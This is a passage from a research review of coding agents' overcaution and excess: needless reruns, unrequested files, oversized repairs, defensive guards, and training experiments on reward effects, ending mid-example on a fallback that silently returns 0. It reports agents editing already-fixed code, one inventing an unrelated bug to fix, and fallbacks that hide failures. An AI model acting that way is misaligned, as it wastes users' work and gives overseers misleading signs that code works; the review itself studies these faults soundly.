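*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents take one common precaution, writing new test files during a repair. On the same 500 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote such files 83.6% of the time and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them 2.4% of the time and solved 71.8%. One model may need the tests more than the other, so the small difference in solve rates doesn't show that the tests are almost useless.

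A fairer comparison keeps the model the same. When Chen and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write new test files, it read 49.0% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and solved 13 fewer tasks. With the same instruction, DeepSeek v3.2 read 32.9% fewer tokens and solved 9 fewer tasks. Neither loss is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include a drop of about six percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests were needless.

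If the losses are real, each model used about 12 million extra input tokens for each additional task solved. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, each additional repair would cost $12, which many companies would gladly pay. If the losses are due to chance, the extra tokens produced no additional repairs.

Rerunning a test on unchanged code reveals nothing new unless the test gives unpredictable results. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found that asking agents to be certain added an average of 1.75 tool calls after they had already succeeded, and that the number rose in all six models tested. In the worst case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times. Runs with heavy repetition of this kind took three times as long as clean runs and did not succeed more often.

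### Acting when there is nothing to do

Besides caution, an agent may do extra work because its instructions and training have led it to treat doing something as success. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 bug reports from SWE-bench in which the correct repair had been applied before the agent started. The right response was to leave the program alone, although the agent could still edit tests, comments and documentation. Across five models, agents changed working code in 35–65% of cases.

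The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The figures below are the shares of runs in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

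Telling the agents that finding nothing to fix was an acceptable result helped, but telling them to check first did not. The records of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs show that it recognised the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs when told to check first and 81.0% when told that finding nothing was acceptable, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone in the second case. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

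This is hard to explain as excessive caution, because needless edits went with less checking. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the bug report, it looked at the project's history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly made no change, but in 31.4% of the runs where it made a needless one. An earlier write-up of the experiment by ETH SRI, the group's laboratory in Zurich, describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mini edited the part of the web framework Django that opens a PostgreSQL database shell, and only afterwards ran the relevant test. A cautious programmer would have run the test first. In another run, GLM-5 found that an earlier change had already fixed the reported bug, then invented a different bug in unrelated code and edited that code to fix it.

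The improved instruction has a serious drawback. On 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct repair with a faulty one written by a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code untouched in 70.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the instruction that allowed for making no change, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Both models were at least as likely to leave a bad repair alone as a good one, although the two sets of tasks are not identical. The instruction made them less likely to change the code but no better at telling whether it worked. It did no measurable harm on ordinary tasks where nobody had attempted a repair.

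*ParanoiaEval* can't fully separate caution from a tendency to keep working. An agent that runs the whole test suite unasked may be guarding against a failure, or it may be continuing because it hasn't been told to stop. Requests for confirmation are the clearest sign of caution, since they delay the work instead of adding to it.

### Too much activity, too little reading

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found both tendencies in the same agents. Its benchmark has about 7,400 narrow assignments, such as completing one function, deleting one file, or running a function and reporting the result. The study tested ten combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that gives the model its tools. The figures describe models from 2025, which are older than those in *ParanoiaEval*.

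When the task was only to run or test a function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 left behind unrequested files in 79% of runs. Many were test and draft scripts, which are understandable for a testing task. Another agent-model combination made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages, in 53% of runs. On tasks that asked for new code, the worst combination wasted computing resources in 35% of runs, for instance by repeating failed commands without making progress. These are the highest rates for each fault, and many combinations had far lower ones.

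The most common fault was in how agents read files. Up to 98.5% of runs failed a measure of whether the agent had opened the files it needed. The measure also penalises reading too many files, but when the researchers inspected runs by hand, they found that agents tended to act before looking at the code their task depended on. Claude Code failed this measure in 73.5% of the same group of runs in which it often left extra files. An agent can add unwanted test scripts and still not read the files it needs to decide what to test.

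On these run-or-test tasks, Qwen3-Coder left unrequested files in 5.5% of runs with the framework smolagents, 37% with Agno and 78% with OpenHands. The model's training was identical in all three, so training rewards can't be the only reason that agents do more than their users ask.

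## How much unneeded code do they write, and what does it cost?

To count unneeded code, a researcher has to know how much code the task needed. Zhu and colleagues broke working code themselves, so they knew what repair it needed. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests, and put one or two small faults into each, such as changing `<=` to `<` or shifting an index by one. They kept only the functions that then failed their tests. In half of the functions, the repair changes a single token (one name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and it never changes more than two lines.

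### Measuring an oversized repair

The main measure is excess edit distance. For two versions of a function, let *d* be the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess is then

*E* = *d*(model's repair, broken function) − *d*(known repair, broken function).

Suppose a broken function has 100 tokens, one of them wrong. The known repair changes only that token, so its distance from the broken function is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes the same change and adds 50 tokens of checks, its repair has a distance of 51/150, or 0.34. The excess is the difference between the two distances, 0.33.

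A second measure, added cognitive complexity, estimates how much harder the function has become to follow. It is the repair's cognitive complexity score minus the known repair's score. A function scores a point for each branch, loop or exception handler, more points when these are nested, and a point for each run of *and* or *or* conditions. In the shop example, the short version of `average_price` scores 0 and the long one scores 7.

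Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess distance in 94.8% of pairs and the one with less added complexity in 72.7%. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with a high excess distance, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and a legitimate alternative fix in 17, and could not decide on the other four.

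### How far models differ

Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same function with an off-by-one error, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. GPT-5.4 repaired the error with 60 new lines, including a routine for resampling a curve, which the tests did not require.

Over all 400 functions the differences are smaller but still large. These figures are for models running with reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting for GPT-5:

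| Model | Repairs that pass | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 0.397 | 2.88 |

The models that added the most code passed no more often than the others, and perhaps less often. But a comparison between models can't show how often GPT-5.4 would pass if it left out its checks.

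Reasoning had no consistent effect on unneeded code. It roughly halved the added complexity of Claude Sonnet 4.6's repairs, but raised the added complexity of GPT-5.5's from 0.79 to 1.02 without changing their excess distance. Larger models did not reliably write less unneeded code either. In a family of Qwen coding models, excess distance rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 with 32 billion, even though larger models in the family generally repaired more functions.

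The set-up may have encouraged some of this excess. The prompt asked the model to "fix and complete" the function, and adding a short request to keep the original code reduced the excess in every model. The models also saw each function without the code that calls it, so they couldn't check whether a bad input could ever arrive, as an agent working in a repository can.

### What the extra code does

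To find out what the extra code was for, Zhu and colleagues enlarged the set to 2,000 broken functions and collected repairs from five leading models. Of the 8,195 repairs that passed, 530 had an excess distance of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 labelled these 530 without being told which model wrote each one, and could give a repair several labels.

The most common label was defensive generalization, meaning broad validation, checks or fallbacks that the fix did not need. It applied to 64.2% of the 530. In one case, the fix only had to make a guard accept numbers written as text. GPT-5.5 also added code to parse JSON, handle lists and single values, reject infinite numbers and chain exceptions, and it relabelled the plot.

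Almost as many repairs, 63.2%, solved the whole task again instead of patching the existing code. Some repairs also changed the function's return value or side effects (34.7%) or added features such as extra plotting (23.6%). Changing a return value or side effect can cause problems even when every test passes. For example, when asked to repair a function that logs processor use one record per line, GPT-5.5 made it write a single JSON array instead, which would break any program that reads the log line by line.

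The 64.2% figure describes extreme cases and depends heavily on one model. It falls to 53.0% without GPT-5.5's own repairs, which implies that about 81% of GPT-5.5's heavily over-edited repairs had the defensive label. A later review of all 8,195 passing repairs gives a better idea of the usual rate. Almost none of the repairs with no excess had the label, compared with about a third of those with an excess between 0.1 and 0.3 and two-thirds of those at 0.5 or above. Across all groups, roughly a quarter of passing repairs contained defensive code that the fix did not need.

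### Programs that grow over many changes

A few surplus lines in a ten-line function are easy to delete, but they could accumulate as a program grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies whether they do by having agents build on their own code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for 196 stages in all. The agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it at each later stage, starting each time with only the existing code and a new specification. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text, and later stages add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The specifications describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests.

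The benchmark measures verbosity as the share of lines that are either copies of other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. Its other measure, structural erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function *f* gets a mass,

mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √*SLOC*(*f*),

where *CC* is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, and *SLOC* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a *CC* above 10. For example, four functions of 25 lines with 4 paths each have a mass of 20 apiece. A 100-line function with 30 paths has a mass of 300. A program made of these five has an erosion of 300/380, or 0.79.

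Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The model had replaced a standard routine for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

On average, 44% of the lines in the agents' programs counted as verbose, compared with 19% in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the open-source projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that verbosity grew about seven times as fast in the agents' programs. That figure is less reliable because it compares one stage of a benchmark problem, which adds a whole feature, with one human commit, which may change a single line.

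Little of the growth looks like accumulating caution. The agents mostly copied code they already had. Duplicated code increased by 96% between the start and end of a run, while the density of wasteful patterns increased by only 0.3%. The models also rank differently than they did on small repairs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which made some of the largest repairs in the study by Zhu and colleagues, wrote the least verbose and least eroded programs of all 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7, which made some of the smallest repairs, had an erosion of 0.76, level with the worst. A model that avoids changing existing code when fixing a bug may also avoid changing it when the code badly needs reorganising.

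### Plenty of code, poor error handling

As programs in *SlopCodeBench* grew longer and gained more checks, they passed a smaller share of the tests for how a program should behave when something goes wrong. That pass rate fell from 80.1% in the first stage to 62.2% in the last, while the pass rate on tests of ordinary functions fell from 62.7% to 57.7%. Later stages may set harder failure tests, but the results don't show the programs becoming more robust as they grew.

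Reviewers of real projects have also found gaps in agents' error handling. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and then merge or reject) written with Claude Code. Of 475 that maintainers merged, 214 (45.1%) were revised first. The revisions showed that the agent's code often handled errors optimistically, without distinguishing recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones.

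Such code can have many exception handlers and still lack the right one. In the shop example, the program should try again when the connection to the payment service times out, but stop when somebody has deleted the service's password from the settings. A handler that catches every exception and carries on does neither. It adds a needless precaution while omitting a necessary one, so you can't tell from the number of handlers whether a program has too much defence or too little.

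### Does the next agent pay for it?

The usual argument against bloat is that it makes later changes harder. In *SlopCodeBench*, the number of lines at one stage correlated more strongly with the next stage's pass rate (−0.21) and cost (0.50) than erosion did (−0.02 and 0.17). Difficult problems tend to produce both long code and low scores, so these correlations can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

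In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They removed the bodies of functions in real projects and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the result only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and did not already solve the benchmark's original task. The same model then attempted that task twice, once on the agent's version of the code and once on the developers' version.

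Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and equally well in one. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the smaller gaps are probably due to chance. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64.3% of those successes were on human-written code.

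Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which attempt would fail. When the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors, the odds that the failure was on the agent-written side were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). In a typical example, the developers' version raises an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Another model had labelled these changes, and a human check of 50 labels confirmed 48. The complexity and length of the rewritten functions did not predict which attempt would fail.

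This is the closest thing to direct evidence that needless guards and fallbacks hurt later work, but it's limited. The category includes checks the agent removed as well as those it added. Among 262 failures where the agent's function behaved or was built differently from the original, the labelling model traced only 54 (20.6%) to that difference. All the features together explained little of the variation in outcomes.

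Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a different cause in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Five agent systems with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

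Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own work. When success also required all earlier tests to pass, the rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. This was mostly because their earlier work had failed. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own starting code already failed tests from earlier changes, and only 1.9% of attempts from such code passed every test. In one project, Claude Code's solution to the first task split input into lines incorrectly. It solved the second task when starting from the developers' code but not from its own, where it reused the faulty logic.

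In the remaining 647 pairs, where the agent's earlier work passed its tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents succeeded in 56.6% of attempts on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code. The number of surplus lines in an agent's earlier change did not predict whether that change would hinder the next task.

Neither study supports the idea that an agent struggles with code because it's long or complex. Patel and colleagues found that agent-written code was still a handicap in a later task even when it passed its tests, but Pan and colleagues did not. One possible reason is a difference in the tests for the later task. For SWE-Maintain, reviewers confirmed that each hidden test checked something the instructions asked for. Patel and colleagues used existing benchmark tests, which developers had written for their own version of the code. Those tests may depend on error behaviour that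 nobody told the agent to preserve.

Both studies measured how unneeded code affects other agents, not how it affects people. A model can read a 240-line function in seconds, much faster than a tired programmer. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because they would have had to recruit many of them. The evidence that unneeded code burdens people is therefore mainly that developers find smaller repairs easier to review and dislike needless precautions when they see them. It doesn't include measurements of the time they lose.

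### Bloat in real pull requests

If unneeded code were a serious burden, we would expect maintainers to remove it. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, examined 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents and found that 2.66% contained at least one commit that reversed an earlier change. The rate ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. In the 500 reversing commits they read, the most common reason was "unintended side effects and overengineering" (22.33%), followed by code that didn't work (22.13%).

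That category combines two problems, so the share due to overengineering alone is unknown. If the 500 commits are typical, even the whole category makes up about 0.6% of pull requests. But reversal is a drastic step, and a maintainer who finds a function too long is more likely to trim it, ask for a shorter one or let it pass.

The rejection of a pull request is weak evidence about the quality of its code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests and found a reason in the code itself for 22%. Many of the others duplicated existing work or were never meant for merging. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintainer who created a "SLOP" label for low-value contributions written by AI, but it attributes only 0.2% of rejections to a lack of confidence in AI-written code.

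Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to clear failures by the agent and found no visible reason for 33.1%. They counted a failure when tests or other automatic checks failed, or when a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Bloated code that works would not count as a failure, and if a maintainer closed the pull request without comment, it would be counted among the unexplained rejections. Of the 364 merged pull requests in the study, 79.1% had no visible revision after feedback and no visible correction by a reviewer. Either the reviewers saw little to object to, or they didn't think the excess code was worth arguing about.

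## Does training on test results cause the excess?

Companies train their models on different data with different rewards, so comparing the finished models can't show where the extra code and checks come from. A more direct test is to train one model on test results alone and measure it before and after. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this test to measure over-editing.

They used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. The model read a task description and a faulty program, and returned a repaired program in a single reply. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per program, and the reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. Some runs trained on about 10,000 faulty Python programs, and others on about 11,000 in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits.

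### Repairs improved and edits grew

Ke and colleagues define the edit cost of a repair as the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. Changing one line of a 20-line function gives an edit cost of 0.05, and changing 12 lines gives 0.6. They call a repair precise if it passes all the tests and its edit cost is no higher than the reference repair's. They remove comments and layout differences before measuring, so added comments can't inflate the edit cost.

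They tested the models on 164 Python functions and 352 Verilog programs, with 20 attempts at each. The last column of the table divides the precise repairs by all the correct ones:

| Model and language | Correct | Correct and minimal | Minimal share of correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.28% → 89.82% | 60.67% → 47.44% | 70% → 53% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36% → 68.37% | 36.70% → 8.49% | 64% → 12% |
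| 3B, Python | 53.78% → 80.52% | 33.72% → 34.27% | 63% → 43% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91% → 47.90% | 34.08% → 18.55% | 74% → 39% |

Minimal repairs could become a smaller share of correct repairs just because the model now solves harder problems, and solves those by rewriting. This may explain most of the change in the 3B model in Python, where its rate of minimal repairs barely moved while its rate of correct repairs rose by 27 points. It can't explain the 7B model's results, because minimal repairs became rarer among all its attempts. The 3B model also found minimal repairs for fewer Python functions after training. Given ten attempts at each function, it found at least one minimal repair for 42% of functions, down from 61%.

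The decline also doesn't depend on the strict definition of a minimal repair. When repairs can be up to twice as large as the reference, the 7B model's rate of minimal repairs still falls from 71% to 61% in Python and from 49% to 24% in Verilog. A parallel run that differed only in deducting reward for large edits did not show the decline, so the training tasks and the additional training can't explain it. For these models and tasks, rewarding correctness alone caused over-editing.

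The experiment doesn't show that the models became more defensive, because an edit can be large without adding any protection. In one example, a function that rounds numbers written as text had two rounding instructions swapped. A model trained only on correctness replaced the whole function with a shorter one that still rounded some negative numbers wrongly and no longer checked for empty text.

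Ke and colleagues describe the trained models as making large changes to hit on a correct solution, without locating the error. This was easy because the task description lets a model write a new program and ignore the faulty one. If new programs pass more often than attempts to find the bug, rewriting earns more reward, and there is no penalty for changing lines unnecessarily. The effect may be smaller in a large repository, where an agent can't replace everything as easily.

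### Why a needless rerun gets no signal

A rewrite can change the test result because it changes the program. Rerunning a test that has passed changes neither the program nor the result, and the outcome reward works differently in this case. Luo and colleagues define a silent fork as a turn at which some of the agent's possible next actions are excessive and others are not, but all are equally likely to end in success.

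Suppose the requested test has passed, and the agent submits its work with probability *p* or reruns the test with probability 1 − *p*. If it succeeds 97% of the time either way, its expected reward is

0.97*p* + 0.97(1 − *p*) = 0.97,

whatever the value of *p*. Training moves *p* in the direction that raises the expected reward, and here neither direction does.

The general proof takes one more step. A turn contributes to the training update the sum, over all possible actions *a*, of ∇π(*a*) · *Q*(*a*). Here π(*a*) is the probability of the action, ∇π(*a*) is how that probability changes with the model's parameters, and *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward after the action. At a silent fork *Q*(*a*) is the same number *c* for every action, so

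Σ ∇π(*a*) · *c* = *c* · ∇Σ π(*a*) = *c* · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in one is cancelled by decreases in the others.

Real forks come close to this ideal. Luo and colleagues traced 317 successful runs of a 4-billion-parameter model to the first excessive action, and at 316 of these points neither that action nor the moderate alternative changed the repository. Across the model's training rollouts, overcautious runs succeeded 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%. Overcaution could have helped slightly, or the two groups could have had different mixes of tasks. Overcautious runs had no such advantage among four leading commercial and open models, where they succeeded 98.8–100% of the time and the other runs 100%.

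The proof applies only to the average update, and any single group of rollouts can still push the model either way by chance. It also covers only what the fork itself contributes. A model uses the same parameters at every turn, so what it learns on other tasks can change what it does at a silent fork. Luo and colleagues did not train a model on outcomes alone. Their GRPO run also withheld reward for excess, but the excess did not fall. Before they trained the model, it already overchecked in 70.3% of runs without a stated limit.

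Rewrites can thus come directly from the reward, but reruns need another explanation.

### Caution carried over from harder tasks

Agents may learn to check their work on hard tasks, where checking helps, and keep doing it on easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task in ten is hard, and that running the full test suite raises the chance of success by five percentage points on hard tasks and makes no difference on the rest. A model that always runs the suite would then succeed half a percentage point more often than one that never does. A model that ran the suite only on hard tasks would get the same reward, so training doesn't teach models to tell the two kinds of task apart.

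The best demonstration of such a spillover comes from question answering. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. The model gained a point for a right answer, lost points for a wrong one and scored zero for abstaining. The mixture was hard enough that answering every question lost points on average.

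The researchers then tracked 500 easy questions that were not used in training. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

Che and colleagues repeated the training with the reward signal removed from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions, so the caution on easy questions had come from the reward signal on the hard ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the same collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again, so the effect may fade with enough training.

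Ke and colleagues found that over-editing also carries over from one programming language to another. After correctness-only training in Python, a model's rate of minimal repairs in Verilog fell from 36.38% to 10.88%, and its rate of correct repairs fell from 57.12% to 48.81%. Since the larger edits came with fewer correct repairs in Verilog, rewards in that language can't have taught the model to over-edit.

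Neither experiment involved reruns, and abstaining, unlike checking, gives up the chance of a right answer. But the experiments do give some support to the carry-over explanation, which is compatible with the zero gradient at silent forks.

### Habits from earlier training

Another explanation is that models pick up defensive code from the programs and tutorials they read in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. If so, models with little test-based training should show the habit too. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) examined four small models from 2024 that companies had further trained to follow requests. On 230 Java tasks from real projects, the human-written functions contained about two conditions each, such as a check that a list isn't empty, while the models' functions contained 1.39 to 1.78. About 1–3% of the models' functions caught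 exceptions, a similar share to the human code.

By the study's index, 43.1% of the models' functions were less robust than the human versions and 14.1% were more robust. This counts against the idea that pretraining alone produces excess guards, and matches faul_sname's memory that older models wrote short, fragile code. It's weak evidence about today's agents, though, because the models had at most 7 billion parameters, their replies were limited to 300 tokens, and companies have changed their training data since.

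The same study suggests that later training would need to do little to make models add more guards. Where a needed condition was missing, the word "if" was among the model's three most likely next tokens in 69% of cases. Pretraining had already made a guard a likely continuation, and a modest reward for passing more tests could make it the most likely one. Two of the four models belong to the family that Ke and colleagues later trained on correctness alone, but their study measured the size of edits, not the number of guards.

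Human raters could also have encouraged the habit. Many companies train models on people's choices between two answers, and a rater in a hurry may mistake a long function full of checks for a careful one. This could explain guards and long code, but it explains reruns less well, since a rater who sees only the finished code doesn't know how often the agent ran the tests. But developers who looked closely preferred smaller repairs in the study by Zhu and colleagues, and those in *ParanoiaEval* were less satisfied with runs that contained needless precautions. Raters who are paid to compare many answers quickly might judge differently.

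A bias towards length can also come from the training algorithm. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original GRPO formula, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Each token in a failed 4,000-token attempt is therefore discouraged a quarter as strongly as each token in a failed 1,000-token attempt. The formula also reinforces short successes more strongly than long ones, so the overall effect depends on how often the model fails. This effect probably doesn't explain the growth that Ke and colleagues saw, because their listed settings give every token equal weight.

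Wei and colleagues' results show why the habit alone is weak evidence of its cause. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 7.7% of factual questions. Reinforcement learning that scored abstentions as wrong answers reduced this to 0.2%. Training the model to imitate correct answers, without rewards, reduced it to zero. An agent that adds too many guards could likewise have learned to do so from rewards or from examples, including examples written by another model that had learned the habit from rewards.

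### A default of writing robust code

Models may also aim for robust, production-ready code unless a user says otherwise. This would explain why the agents in *ParanoiaEval* took far fewer precautions when a user had specified how much caution was enough. It would also explain Karpathy's complaint that agents wrote nanochat as if it were commercial software.

Training on test results doesn't explain the protections that models leave out. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code by seven models in four languages, and repeatedly found weak input handling and missing boundary checks. A model may aim for robustness and fail, but these errors suggest that models add familiar-looking protection out of habit more than from considered judgement about what could go wrong.

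Some apparent overcaution may be a reasonable reading of an unclear request. In many of Luo and colleagues' tasks without a stated limit, the whole instruction was to see whether the tests pass now and report the result. Their checker counts running the full suite as excessive on these tasks, although the user has not named any particular test. The four leading models ran the full suite in about half of their attempts at these tasks, and a developer might well do the same.

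The software around the model can also prompt reruns. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the small model reran the requested test after it had passed and the software had just reminded the agent of the required reply format. Given the same history, GLM-5.3 also reran the test in two of four samples, and in one it explained that it would repeat the test "in the required format to confirm". The reminder is enough to explain that rerun, without fear of failure or a reward for passing.

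### Experiments that change the penalty

If lopsided penalties cause caution, changing them should change how cautious a model becomes. The clearest experiments concern abstention. Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and tested rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining.

They did not vary the penalty for a wrong answer directly, but their results can be read that way. Their version of GRPO ignores any constant added to all rewards and any positive number that multiplies them. If *r* is the reward for abstaining, subtracting *r* from every reward and dividing by 1 − *r* leaves a right answer at 1, puts abstaining at 0 and gives a wrong answer −(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). The three settings therefore amount to penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3:

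| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty for a wrong answer | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

The model abstained more as the penalty rose. Raising the penalty from 1/3 to 1 mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions, and right answers fell by only 1.1 points. Raising it from 1 to 3 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. This still increased the reward under a penalty of 3, because the avoided errors would have subtracted 10.8 points, more than the 6.1 lost from right answers. The model was therefore not overcautious by the standard of its own reward, though a user who minds wrong answers less might find it overcautious.

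*Honesty over Accuracy* varied the error penalty directly in mathematics and logic puzzles. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstentions rose from almost none to 34.39%. The model lost roughly 26 percentage points of right answers and avoided about 9 points of wrong ones, which again increases total reward at a penalty of 10.

Telling a model about a penalty had far less effect than training with one. In the same study, 11 leading models were told that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. On school mathematics problems, they almost never abstained, and their error rates hardly changed. This supports the view that such habits come from training rewards, although it doesn't show which rewards produce the habits of coding agents.

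*Abstain-R1* (2026) is closer to the case of a guard that carries no penalty, because it varied the deduction for needless caution. Its models lost 0, 0.5 or 1 point for abstaining on a question that had an answer. With no deduction, they refused many more answerable questions, and their accuracy on those questions fell sharply. The full-point deduction led to fewer false refusals and higher accuracy than the half-point one.

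These experiments show that how errors are scored relative to caution can change how cautious a model becomes. They don't show how large the effect is in coding, where adding a guard, unlike abstaining, usually doesn't reduce the reward.

### How to isolate the cause in coding agents

A decisive experiment would start from one instruction-tuned model with no previous training on test results. Researchers would train three copies on the same repository tasks for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. The first copy would earn 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The second would also lose a little for each unneeded guard, changed line or test run. The third would earn 1 or 0 at random, which would show any growth in the excess caused by the algorithm or by chance.

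Testing whether crash penalties make models overcautious about exceptions requires a reward with three outcomes, because the size of the penalty does not affect which code a pass-or-fail reward favours. Further copies of the model could score 1 for a pass, 0 for a program that runs but gives a wrong answer, and −λ for a crash, with λ set to 0, 1 or 4. Catching an exception and returning a wrong value would then score λ points more than crashing. If lopsided penalties cause needless fallbacks, they should become more common as λ rises.

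The researchers would have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that when a model rarely answers, this division makes it learn as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1, whatever the actual penalty. Similarly, a single crash among 15 wrong answers would count the same for any λ above zero.

Two further changes would separate the remaining explanations. Removing the reward signal from hard tasks, as Che and colleagues did with hard questions, would show whether that signal causes the needless checks on easy tasks. Training some copies with tests that include malformed inputs and others with tests that don't would show whether guards spread because they help code pass more tests.

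| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Test-based rewards encourage guards | Guards increase under the pass-or-fail reward but not under random rewards, and increase most when tests include malformed inputs |
| Harsher treatment of crashes encourages fallbacks | Needless fallbacks increase with λ |
| Checking carries over from hard tasks | Reruns on easy tasks stop increasing when hard tasks give no reward signal |
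| Pretraining or human ratings created the habit | The excess is already present at the start and grows little in any copy |

The measurements would need to count guards, fallbacks, changed lines and reruns separately, on held-out pairs of tasks like those in *ParanoiaEval*. They should also cover several points in training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, so a single measurement could have suggested that the penalty leads to either frequent or rare abstention on easy puzzles.

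A university laboratory could run a small version of the experiment. Ke and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and Luo and colleagues ran twelve rounds of agent training on four GPUs, with each round taking about two hours. Repeating every condition several times would multiply the computing time, but small differences between single runs could easily be due to chance.

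## When does caution turn into hiding failures?

A second test run or an unneeded type check wastes time or space, but the user can still see whether the program works. Some fallbacks hide failures from the user by replacing an error with a value that looks normal.

Suppose the online shop keeps its delivery fees in a database, and an agent writes this function to look one up:

```python
def delivery_fee(db, region):
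    try:
        row = db.fetch_one("SELECT fee FROM fees WHERE region = ?", region)
        return row["fee"]
    except Exception:
        log.warning("No fee found, using 0")
        return 0
```

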